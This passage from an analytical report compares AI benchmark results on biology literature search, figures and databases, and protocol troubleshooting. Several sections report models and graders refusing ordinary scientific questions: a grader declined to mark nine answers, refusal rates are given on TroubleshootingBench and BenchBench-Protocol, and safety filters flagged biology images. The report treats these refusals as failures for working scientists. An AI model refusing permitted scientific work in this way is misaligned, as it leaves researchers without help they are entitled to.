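For comparison, nine people who had or were working toward a PhD in biology or a related science answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week and could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse paid them $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance.

Because LitQA2 lets both people and models decline to answer, it has two main scores:

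precision = right answers / questions answered

accuracy = right answers / all questions

| | Precision | Accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% | 21.9% |
| Human researchers | 73.8% | 67.7% | about 8% |

Out of 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 66 right and 12 wrong and declined 22. The humans got about 68 right and 24 wrong, which implies that they declined eight. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in precision was statistically significant.

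"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for precision on this test, but some of the advantage may come from the instructions. FutureHouse asked the humans to get as many questions right as possible, which gave them a reason to guess when unsure, particularly on a multiple-choice test. If wrong answers had been penalized, they would probably have declined to answer more often and had higher precision. The nine participants' accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

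FutureHouse built both PaperQA2 and the test, so the agent could have been overfitted to the test questions. To check, FutureHouse wrote 101 new questions after finishing most of the engineering, and PaperQA2 did about as well on these as on the original 147. The agent cost $1 to $3 per query, less than FutureHouse paid the humans.

When LAB-Bench launched, the models were tested without tools and scored far below humans on LitQA2. Rodriques expected that the right tools might let them match humans in some categories. PaperQA2 matched humans on LitQA2 within two months, using language models that were already available.

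### LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA

LABBench2 replaced LitQA2 with an open-response test, LitQA3. Most of its 168 questions are new, and the rest are reworded from LitQA2. Two similar tests cover patents and clinical trials, which drug developers often need to search. For each question, the model must identify one specific document, and for some it must also read a table or figure in that document.

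The leading scores on the LABBench2 leaderboard in August 2026 were:

| Test | Questions | Leading score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | 168 | 85.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| PatentQA | 121 | 90.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| TrialQA | 120 | 93.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro |

Each score has a margin of error of about five points. Papers may be harder than patents and trials partly because many journals charge for the full text, while patent offices and trial registries publish their records for free. The leaderboard gives one score per test and doesn't report precision separately, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 Pro answered the other 15% of LitQA3 questions incorrectly or declined to answer them, a difference that matters to scientists.

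The scores seem reproducible. In June 2026 Generality Labs, which maintains its own version of the test code, ran GPT-5.2 with tools on LitQA3 and measured 79.9%, close to the 81.5% that Laurent and colleagues had reported. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded the answers, refused to mark nine of the 168, and the 79.9% excludes them. Including them would put the score between 76%, if all nine were wrong, and 81%, if all were right.

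The answers to LitQA3 questions are in the main text of papers. On the same leaderboard, the best score for questions about supplementary files was only 37%, so an AI that finds the right paper may still miss information in the files published with it.

### What search tools add

Laurent and colleagues found that tools brought particularly clear gains on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA. The leaderboard compares models with and without tools as averages across the whole LABBench2 suite, including its sequence and protocol tasks:

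| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 15 |

Giving the models tools changed their ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.2 rose from fourth of the five models to first, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to third. Knowing a lot of biology and searching well are apparently different abilities, at least in these models.

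Some of the gain in the table may come from extra reasoning rather than tools, because the runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting. The averages are also not fully comparable, because those with tools cover 14 of the 15 tests, while most of those without tools cover all 15.

### Scores for newer models

The newest models on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. In September, Google included LABBench2 in its benchmark table for the launch of Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists scores of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Claude Opus 5.

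This looks like a jump of 25 points in a few months from the leaderboard's best average of 60.9%. Better scores on literature questions could explain very little of it. If we take the best score by any model on each of the 15 tests, the average is 67%. Perfect scores on LitQA3, PatentQA, TrialQA and SourceQuality, the test of study selection, would raise that only to 70%. Either the newer models had improved enormously on figures, databases and DNA sequences, or Google used a different selection of tasks or a more helpful harness. We can't tell which from a single overall figure, and it is weak evidence about literature search.

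### Judging whether a study is suitable

A systematic review tries to collect all the sound evidence on a narrow question, usually in medicine. Reviewers read many studies that look relevant and exclude most of them, often because a study has the wrong kind of patient or no control group. SourceQuality tests whether a model can work out why reviewers excluded a study.

Each of the test's 150 questions gives a study's DOI and the research question, says that a panel of experts judged the study unsuitable, and asks for the experts' reason. If the research question were whether an exercise programme prevents falls in people over 70, and the study followed people aged 50 to 65, a good answer would point to the participants' age. Laurent and colleagues gave the model no checklist of possible faults because they wanted to know whether it could notice the most important problem unprompted.

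Gemini 3 Pro leads SourceQuality with 90.0%. This is impressive if the model is really reasoning about study design, and a tool that reliably explained exclusions would save reviewers a lot of tedious work. But the question reveals that the experts rejected the study. In a real review, the main task is deciding whether to reject it, and wrongly rejecting a good study can change the result. Because the test includes no suitable studies, a model that found fault with every paper could still get full marks.

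The reviews behind the questions are open access, so a model with web search might also find the review and read the panel's reasons instead of working out the answer. Laurent and colleagues checked by hand that an expert could answer each question from the research question and the study design alone, which shows that the questions are fair but doesn't stop a model from looking up the answers.

### Combining many papers

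Most literature work involves combining findings, which is harder to mark than a single fact. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar for this work. The agent retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft, and searches again to fill the gaps. Scientists preferred its answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time when it used a small open model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. The scientists liked the breadth of OpenScholar's answers, which is useful in a review, though people can also mistake length for quality.

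Ai2 also runs AstaBench, a benchmark of more than 2,400 research problems in four categories, one of which is finding and understanding literature. That category includes a version of LitQA2, but much of AstaBench is about computer science. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), published in April, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first overall, with a score of 58.0% at an average of $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61 per problem and narrowly beat the best Claude model in the literature category.

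The best overall score in August 2025 was about 53%. Top scores later rose substantially on coding and on complete research projects, but only moderately on literature. Agents were already fairly good at literature search in 2025, so they may have had less room to improve. Alternatively, better reasoning may help less when the hard part is finding and weighing the right papers.

SciConBench, a more demanding test from Princeton University, suggests that AI still has plenty of room to improve. It launched with about 9,100 questions, each paired with an expert-written conclusion. An agent has to search the web and reach its own conclusion, while the test software blocks the sources that contain the answer. The best agent in the initial study had a factual F1 score of 0.337 out of a possible 1.

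The 0.337 is not directly comparable to the 85% on LitQA3, because only one of the two benchmarks gives partial credit. Still, the low score is unsurprising, because a SciConBench conclusion may depend on several findings, while a LitQA3 question has one answer in one paper. An agent loses points on SciConBench if it misses a finding or adds a false one.

Skarlinski and colleagues also tried finding contradictions, another task that depends on comparing papers. Their system extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers and searched the literature for evidence against them. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Human experts checked 100 of these and agreed with 70%. From this, Skarlinski and colleagues estimated that biology papers contain at least 1.64 contradicted claims on average.

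That estimate is uncertain because, in an earlier test with known answers, the system wrongly flagged 7% of sound claims. At that rate, a paper with 35 claims, all sound, would produce about 2.5 false alarms, slightly more than the number of contradictions the system actually found per paper. The evidence that the contradictions are real therefore depends on the human check, and the experts in that check had seen the system's reasoning. When other experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing that reasoning, they agreed with one another 76% of the time and with the system only 60% of the time. Skarlinski and colleagues suspected that the system was overconfident.

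### Wrong and invented citations

A language model can cite a paper that does not exist, give the wrong details for a real one, or cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Invented references are the best-known problem. Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o without a search system invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked about recent research. A model that writes references from memory produces text that looks like a reference without checking that the paper exists.

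How often a model invents citations depends heavily on the topic. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 citations. About 20% were invented. The share was 6% for major depression, which has a huge literature, and almost 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. Of the references to real papers, 45% had mistakes, such as a wrong date or DOI. This pattern is a problem because researchers are most likely to want help with unfamiliar topics that few papers cover.

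Search tools largely stop models from citing papers that do not exist, since the model can link to pages it has opened. They do less to ensure that those pages support the model's claims. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the sources that models gave for answers to medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support from the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The checker's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its errors cannot easily account for the whole 30%.

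Agents designed for scientific literature did better even in 2024. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Experts then graded statements from these and the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. The cited source did not support 13.5% of the agent's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. About half of the agent's unsupported statements had faulty reasoning, and most of the others were probably true but had the wrong citation. However, Wikipedia is a fairly low standard for scientific writing, and a review with one unsupported statement in every seven or eight would need thorough checking before anyone relied on it.

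GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models with search probably cite more accurately. Invented references have also reached published research. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of the papers and a far smaller share of their references, but all of those papers had passed peer review. The field is also not biology. Software can catch an invented reference by looking up its title or DOI, but someone has to read the paper to catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim.

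## Can AI read figures, tables, supplementary files and databases?

By mid-2026, the best language models could read most tables and figures in biology papers when given the image, but they did much worse when they had to fetch a figure themselves. The leading models of early 2026 failed more than half of the questions about supplementary files and databases, although by June a newer model with better tools answered most of them.

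These skills matter because a paper's text reports only some of its results. Suppose a team switches off thousands of genes, one at a time, to see which losses make cancer cells resistant to a drug. The text may name the five strongest hits, a figure may show how much each one changed cell survival, and a supplementary spreadsheet may list every gene tested. The raw sequencing data usually goes to a public archive such as the Gene Expression Omnibus. A biologist who wants to confirm that the gene they study had no effect will probably need the spreadsheet, since the text rarely mentions such genes.

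### The original tests

LAB-Bench had a multiple-choice test for each of these sources. In FigQA and TableQA, the model received an image of a figure or table and had to answer a question that required some interpretation. SuppQA questions were about details in a paper's supplementary files. DbQA questions were about entries in biological databases, and some required more than one database.

DbQA was one of the hardest parts of the suite in 2024 because models had little access to search tools, as Laurent and colleagues point out. FigQA allows a fairer comparison with people because the model receives all the information required to answer. Human experts scored 77% on FigQA, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards.

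Models took longer to beat human experts at reading figures than at some other parts of LAB-Bench. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on four of the benchmark's tests in November 2025, the model beat the experts on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning but not on figures. Five months later, Anthropic reported a model that beat them on figures too.

| Model | Date of report | FigQA without tools | FigQA with tools |
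|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 52.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54.9% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.9% | 90.7% |

The November and April rows are not strictly comparable. In November the only tool cropped the image, and the models without it also had extended reasoning switched off. By April the models had reasoning in both columns and could use Python's image-analysis libraries. Anthropic had also replaced the model grader, because the old one sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts that lowered the scores. These changes may explain some of the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but they don't explain the 21-point jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview without tools, because both of those models were tested under the April conditions.

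In November, tools and reasoning together helped the stronger model more, adding 14 points for Opus 4.5 and 11 for Sonnet 4.5. By June the pattern had reversed, and tools added only two points for Mythos 5. One reason is that Mythos 5 had little room left to improve. Another may be that it received images at higher resolution and so had less need to crop them. Models receive a shrunken copy of a large image, and shrinking a figure with a dozen panels can make the axis labels illegible unless the model crops and enlarges them. In a different test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview images up to 1,568 pixels along the longer side and Mythos 5 images up to 2,576 pixels, about 2.7 times the area.

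### Precise values and remembered answers

Multiple-choice questions about a figure often take only a rough reading to answer. Chartography, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, is stricter because answers must fall within a range that experts set for each chart. It covers 100 specialised types of chart. Few are specific to biology, but the set includes Kaplan–Meier curves, which medical researchers use to show the share of patients still alive over time.

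Tools greatly improved scores on this test. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% when it could crop the image and analyse it with code. Mythos 5 went from 36.0% to 85.2%. On FigQA, Mythos 5 gained almost nothing from tools, so its 89% there without tools probably overstates how precisely it could read a value off an axis by sight. Newer models depend less on tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later model, lists a Chartography score of 73.4% without tools.

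A model can also answer a question about a figure without relying on the figure. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level problems in materials science, found that leading models often got the right answer from memorised knowledge of the subject. The same could easily happen in biology, for example with a graph showing that a well-known drug lowers blood pressure. To prevent this as far as possible, the question writers for LABBench2 were told to ask only questions that could be answered from the figure alone and not from the paper's text.

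### The same question with less and less help

For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues replaced all the old figure and table questions. Each new question comes in three versions. One includes the image, one includes the whole paper, and the default gives only the question.

The leading scores on the public leaderboard kept by Laurent and colleagues were:

| What the model receives | Figures (FigQA2) | Tables (TableQA2) |
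|---|---|---|
| The image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| The whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Only the question | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on all three versions of the 101 figure questions. When given the image, it got 34 wrong, mostly because it misread the figure. It got two more wrong when it had to locate the figure in the paper, a difference too small to mean anything, and another 22 wrong when it also had to find the paper.

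Laurent and colleagues stress the last of these losses and call the models' reading of supplied images impressive. That praise is fair for tables, but on figures GPT-5.2 missed more questions because of reading errors than for all other reasons combined.

The loss of 22 questions is also larger than failed searches alone would suggest. GPT-5.2 got about two thirds as many questions right when it had to find the paper as when it was given the paper. If failed searches were the only cause, it would be finding only about two thirds of the papers. But it scored about 81% on LitQA3, which also requires finding one particular paper, so it can probably find more than that. A likely explanation is that search tools often return a web page's text without its pictures, so the model finds the right paper but never sees the figure.

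For tables, a different model leads each version, so the differences between the rows don't show how much any one model's score dropped. Opus 4.5 had the top score with the image, 95%, and no model scored above 70% with only the question, so Opus 4.5 dropped at least 25 points. GPT-5.2 Pro scored that 70% and could not have scored above 95% with the image, so it dropped at most 25 points.

Tables are easier than figures in every version. A table prints its values, but a reader has to estimate a graph's values from the position of a line or the height of a bar. Tables also often remain as text when a search tool removes a page's images. The leading models scored about seven points lower when they had to find the right table in a paper, perhaps because a paper can have several tables with similar columns.

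A biologist who already has the paper should therefore upload it instead of asking the model to look it up. If the question is about a table, a screenshot of that table may work even better.

### Supplementary files

SuppQA2 has 125 open-response questions about text, tables, figures and data in supplementary files. The top-scoring model, GPT-5.2 Pro, answered 36.8% correctly, 48 percentage points below its score on LitQA3. Both tests require finding a paper, so most of the difference probably comes from the steps after that.

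Laurent and colleagues suspect that supplements are hard for models because they come in so many file types, including PDFs, Excel spreadsheets, plain data files and images. Main texts follow a fairly standard layout, but authors can put almost anything in a supplement, in almost any arrangement. File names often don't help. A paper may refer to "Table S4" while the website offers a download called "media-3.xlsx", and that file may have several sheets. Some spreadsheets have tens of thousands of rows, too many for a model to read reliably. The model has to download the file and write code to find the right row, which it can't do with a tool that only searches and reads web pages.

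### Databases

DbQA2 has 86 questions on 43 data sources. To choose the sources, Laurent and colleagues had a language model go through 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review. The model recorded where each paper's data came from and where the authors deposited their own. The team ranked the sources by the share of papers that used them, reviewed the top of the list by hand and added sources its experts suggested. Biologists then wrote questions for each source.

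This is a sensible way to find out which databases biologists use, though it probably favours fields such as genomics, where depositing data is routine. The questions ask for obscure details so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. The test averages two questions per source, which is too few to show which databases a model handles well. Some answers may go out of date because many databases revise their records.

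Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, answering 39 questions correctly (45.3%). Laurent and colleagues attribute the difficulty to specialised databases with complicated structures, their own identifiers and many entries with similar names. For example, the human gene TP53 is 7157 in the NCBI's gene database and ENSG00000141510 in Ensembl, and its protein is P04637 in UniProt. The name "p21" can mean either of two unrelated proteins. A position on a chromosome also depends on which version of the human reference genome the database uses. A model that mixes up any of these can retrieve a real record that contains a plausible but wrong answer.

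Web search also works poorly for finding database records, because many appear only after someone fills in a form or sends a query in the database's own format. The model has to identify the right database, work out how to query it, and choose the right field from the result. Retrieving a DNA sequence takes similar steps, and models were very poor at that as well.

### Later scores with better tools

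In June 2026 Anthropic published LABBench2 scores for Mythos 5, which could use a command line, a file editor, web search, and a tool for zooming in on and cropping images. Anthropic describes the test as finding and reading evidence on the live web, which suggests that the figure and table scores are for the version that gives the model only the question.

| Test | Best on the leaderboard | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
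|---|---|---|
| Figures (FigQA2) | 42.6% | 48.3% |
| Tables (TableQA2) | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Supplementary files (SuppQA2) | 36.8% | 65.9% |
| Databases (DbQA2) | 45.3% | 74.2% |

Scores for supplementary files and databases each rose by 29 points. With 125 and 86 questions respectively, the margins of error are about plus or minus eight to ten points, so chance does not explain gains this large. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the model rather than its tools. The models on the leaderboard had web search and could run code, but a command line and a file editor are better suited to unpacking downloads and filtering spreadsheets. If the command line has internet access, a model can also query databases directly. On supplementary files, the newer Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview's 66.1%.

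Models improved least on questions about figures, which were also the hardest category for every model that Anthropic compared. With tools, Mythos 5 answered 91% of the old FigQA questions but only 48% of the new ones. GPT-5.2 lost 24 points when it had to find the figure itself, so Mythos 5's larger drop probably has other causes as well, such as harder questions and the lack of answer options. Mythos 5 scored 86.5% on LitQA3, so it can usually find a paper. It is unclear whether it then fails to see the figure or misreads it without a score for the version that supplies the image.

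Few biologists could use Mythos 5 in June because Anthropic restricted it to a small number of trusted partners. The public version, Fable 5, scored lower on the original FigQA. Anthropic attributed the lower score to safety filters that flagged images related to biology.

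## Can AI troubleshoot and adapt laboratory protocols?

By late 2026, the best language models could often diagnose a failed experiment from a written description. They outscored strong specialists on some tests of this skill but scored below them on another. They got around half of the harder questions wrong, and did worse when the answer depended on knowing what an experienced scientist would try first.

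Scientists spend a lot of time troubleshooting protocols. A protocol can have dozens of steps spread over several days, and a mistake on Monday may not show until the results come in on Friday. If scientists then misdiagnose the mistake, they can waste another week. They also have to adapt protocols, because a published procedure rarely matches another laboratory's cells, equipment and chemicals.

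### How a troubleshooting question works

Most benchmarks of this kind start with a working protocol. The question writer changes a step so that the experiment would fail, describes the failed result, and asks for the cause or the fix.

Molecular biologists routinely cut plasmids (small rings of DNA) with EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific six-letter sequence. The scientist mixes the DNA with a buffer and the enzyme, keeps the tube at 37 °C for an hour, and runs the DNA through a gel that separates pieces by size. Suppose the question writer changes 37 °C to 65 °C and reports that the gel showed only uncut plasmid. The right answer is to go back to 37 °C. EcoRI works well at that temperature but soon stops working at 65 °C, which is why laboratories heat the tube to 65 °C to end the reaction.

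The DNA could also be uncut because the enzyme lost its activity in storage, the buffer is wrong, or the plasmid doesn't contain the six-letter sequence. The model has to check these possibilities against the protocol and identify the temperature as the only clear error. This requires knowledge of the normal conditions and of how each mistake would affect the result.

In a multiple-choice version, the options might be to incubate at 37 °C, use twice as much DNA, run the gel for longer, or leave out the magnesium. A model could answer correctly without reading the protocol, because only one of the four changes could help. In an open-response version, the model has to pick out the 65 °C from all the other numbers in the protocol and identify it as the problem.

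### ProtocolQA with and without answer options

FutureHouse's ProtocolQA, the protocol test in LAB-Bench, is multiple choice. In June 2025, Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* already listed it among the largely saturated tests, and in November Claude Opus 4.5 beat LAB-Bench's human experts on it.

OpenAI took 108 of the questions, removed the multiple-choice options, and had models write short answers. For comparison, it gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience, whose 80th-percentile score was 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July 2026, the highest of the three models released that day. In September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores differ by about two questions, and each has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference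 is not evidence of progress or decline.

Models had nearly saturated the multiple-choice version of this test, but they fail more than half the questions without the answer options. Losing the hints in the options must explain some of the drop, and the marking may explain some more. OpenAI calls the planted errors "egregious", yet a scientist who did better than most of the group still missed nearly half of them. Experienced biologists seem unlikely to overlook that many glaring mistakes. More probably, some failures have several reasonable explanations and the answer key has only one. In the EcoRI example, a careful scientist might suggest testing the enzyme on a plasmid that is known to work, which is good advice but would not match the key. If many questions are like this, the highest achievable score is well below 100%.

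The 54% is also a demanding standard because it is roughly the fourth-best score among 19 people. A model can score below it and still do better than many of them. With so few participants, one or two people doing unusually well or badly could have moved it by several points.

FutureHouse published most of the original questions in 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. If so, that exposure hasn't helped them much with the open-response version.

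### BioLP-bench, BioProBench and ProtocolQA2

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes BioLP-bench, which Ivanov released in 2024, as a test of whether a model can identify the step responsible for a critical mistake inserted into a protocol. Answers are simpler to mark than those to an open question about the fix, because the marker only has to check whether the model picked the altered step.

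BioProBench (2025) covers both correcting errors in protocols and writing them. Writing protocols is closer to what a scientist might ask of an assistant, but it is much harder to grade because two laboratories can use different buffers, incubation times and numbers of washes and both get good results. A grader who compares the model's protocol with a single reference has to decide which differences are mistakes and which only reflect habit.

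LABBench2 replaced the original multiple-choice test with ProtocolQA2, which has 125 open-response tasks. The leading score on the benchmark's public leaderboard is 62%, with a margin of error of about eight or nine points. This is well above the scores on OpenAI's version, even though all the models on the leaderboard are older than GPT-6 Astra. The two tests use different questions, so the gap is weak evidence about the models, but it does show that "open-ended protocol questions" can vary widely in difficulty.

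### Are planted errors like real ones?

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg doubt that artificial errors in public protocols resemble the errors people make in practice. They also point out that anyone who wanted to follow such a protocol could look up the correct version. They were writing about people who might misuse biology, but the same is true of a graduate student, who could quickly find the error by comparing the suspicious step with the published one.

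The objection is strong. When a question writer plants an error in a protocol, the text always contains the cause of the failure, but in a real laboratory the cause is often missing from the written protocol. For example, the protocol may specify 37 °C and the scientist may have set the incubator to 37 °C, but the incubator is broken. A model may also have seen the standard protocol many times in training, so it could spot the unusual number without understanding why that number would ruin the experiment.

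Still, spotting an unusual number in a protocol is a useful skill. Students often copy protocols wrongly, and a supervisor who checks their plans does roughly what ProtocolQA tests. A high score does not show whether the model could help when the written plan is correct.

### Unpublished protocols

TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's own test, addresses part of this objection. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each with a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the work and a description of what went wrong. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions, none of them available online.

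In the EcoRI experiment, one such mistake could be poor mixing. Suppliers sell the enzyme in glycerol, which is denser than water, so a drop of it sinks to the bottom of the tube. Without proper mixing, much of the DNA may stay uncut. Many protocols leave out the mixing step because people who do this every week mix without thinking.

Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The table compares the results with those on the open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could help with both medicine and misuse, so it also reports an upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's score that counts every refusal as correct.

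| | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Common, published | Personal, unpublished |
| Experts, 80th percentile | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right | 45.4% | 63.5% |

The models did slightly better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, which suggests they weren't mostly recognising famous protocols. The experts' scores dropped by nearly 18 points. Different experts answered each set of questions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. One plausible reason for a drop is that much unwritten knowledge is specific to a technique or even a laboratory, so a geneticist troubleshooting a protein engineer's personal procedure is partly an outsider. Language models may be less affected because they have read about all of these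 fields.

The public availability of the protocols doesn't seem to have inflated the models' scores. The objection that the mistakes are invented still stands, because experts also made up the ones in TroubleshootingBench, even if they drew on experience.

### Refusals and the ceiling

The gap between Astra's two scores on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points, which means that it refused about 15% of the questions. Counting all of these as right is sensible for OpenAI's purpose, which is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. It is too generous as an estimate of how good the model is. Leaving the refusals out gives a fairer figure:

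accuracy on answered questions = right answers / (all questions − refusals)

Astra's score on the TroubleshootingBench questions it did not refuse is 0.484 / (1 − 0.150), or about 57%. On ProtocolQA, where it refused only 4% of the questions, the same calculation gives 43%, almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Astra may therefore have been considerably better than Sol at the unpublished protocols in TroubleshootingBench but no better at the published ones in ProtocolQA. The calculation assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, which nobody can check from the scores.

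A refusal is a failure for a scientist with an ordinary question, so the 48% is the better guide to what that scientist would get. Even this may be too high, because the products people use can have extra filters that block answers about biology.

OpenAI suspected in July that TroubleshootingBench had become saturated, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.5. It repeated the suspicion in September and is considering retiring the test. A score of 48% is low for saturation, but it could be near the ceiling if many of the remaining questions can't be answered from the information given. The experts' low scores are consistent with that, though Astra's 57% on the questions it answered suggests that there was still some room above 48%. Alternatively, models may have stopped improving for a while at a task they do only moderately well. With 156 questions, the margin of error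 is about eight points, and probably more because each protocol supplies three of the questions, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

### Questions from real laboratory data

OpenAI built Labwork Bench from real laboratory events rather than invented mistakes. It tests whether a model can connect a change in a protocol with its effect on the experiment, for purposes ranging from troubleshooting to improving a procedure that already works. The data are proprietary, so the answers should not be in any model's training data.

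OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% and used more tokens, the units of text for which users pay. The improvement suggests that extra training on biology helps with practical laboratory questions as well as factual ones. However, GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to. Some of the improvement could therefore come from fewer refusals rather than better answers, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

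Labwork Bench is probably closer to real work than ProtocolQA, but it is the hardest of these tests for outsiders to judge. OpenAI describes it in one short paragraph, without a sample question, the number of questions or an expert score, so it is unclear whether a score of 63% is excellent or mediocre. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) has sections on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench but none on Labwork Bench.

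### Changes that scientists really made

Benchling, which runs an online platform for wet-lab work, had a better source of real cases because its contributors had modified published protocols for their own experiments. Sivakumar and colleagues at the company wrote the questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* from the differences between the published and modified versions. Each question comes with the published protocol and is worded as a scientist might ask it of a chatbot.

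Adapting a protocol is difficult because one change usually forces others. Suppose a published protocol is for staining cells on glass coverslips, and a scientist wants to use a plastic plate with 96 small wells instead. The scientist has to use smaller volumes, may have to wash the cells more gently so that they don't come off, and has to focus the microscope through the bottom of the plate. Recalculating the volumes is easy, but a model also has to account for the other changes.

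At least two reviewers checked each task, all of them with a relevant PhD and at least three years' experience as scientists. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only the tasks that the reviewers rated highly, which left 149 tasks from 96 protocols. A model grader gives each criterion in the rubric 0, 1 or 2 marks, and each criterion has a weight:

score = sum of (weight × marks) / sum of (weight × 2)

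If an answer gets full marks on a criterion with weight 5, half marks on one with weight 3 and nothing on one with weight 2, its score is (10 + 3 + 0) / 20, or 65%.

Nine models each attempted every task ten times, with web access and at their highest reasoning settings. The last column of the table shows how well each model would do if someone always picked the best of its ten answers to each task.

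| Model | Average score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Claude Opus 5 led by 12 points, a large margin that a grader's bias toward its own company's models can't explain, because the grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The absolute scores are less certain. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant differences between graders, but their own check suggests otherwise. When Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, scores rose by an average of 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of about four to eight. Opus 5 raised its own scores the most, by nearly 11 points, though it ranked first under both graders.

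Some of the lower scores are partly due to models failing to give a usable answer. GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted responses in 12% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer in 7% of its own. All of these attempts scored zero. Excluding its badly formatted responses, GLM 5.2 would have averaged about 42%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna.

The best-of-ten scores are an upper limit, since a scientist would have to recognise the best answer. They show that a single response often leaves out information the model can produce. Kimi K3 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on average but clearly ahead with ten attempts, because its answers varied more. It might therefore be the better choice, but only for someone willing to read several answers.

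It is hard to say how good 59% is because no human experts took the test. The reviewers judged whether each question was answerable but did not answer it themselves, and a scientist from another laboratory might well miss some of what the rubric requires. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, so models probably do better on the routine adjustments that make up most protocol work.

Real changes are an imperfect standard because scientists sometimes change protocols for poor reasons, such as running out of the usual reagent or finding the better microscope already booked. The reviewers will have removed changes that made no scientific sense, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model's advice would have led to a better experiment. A model might also lose marks for proposing a different change that is as good as the scientist's.

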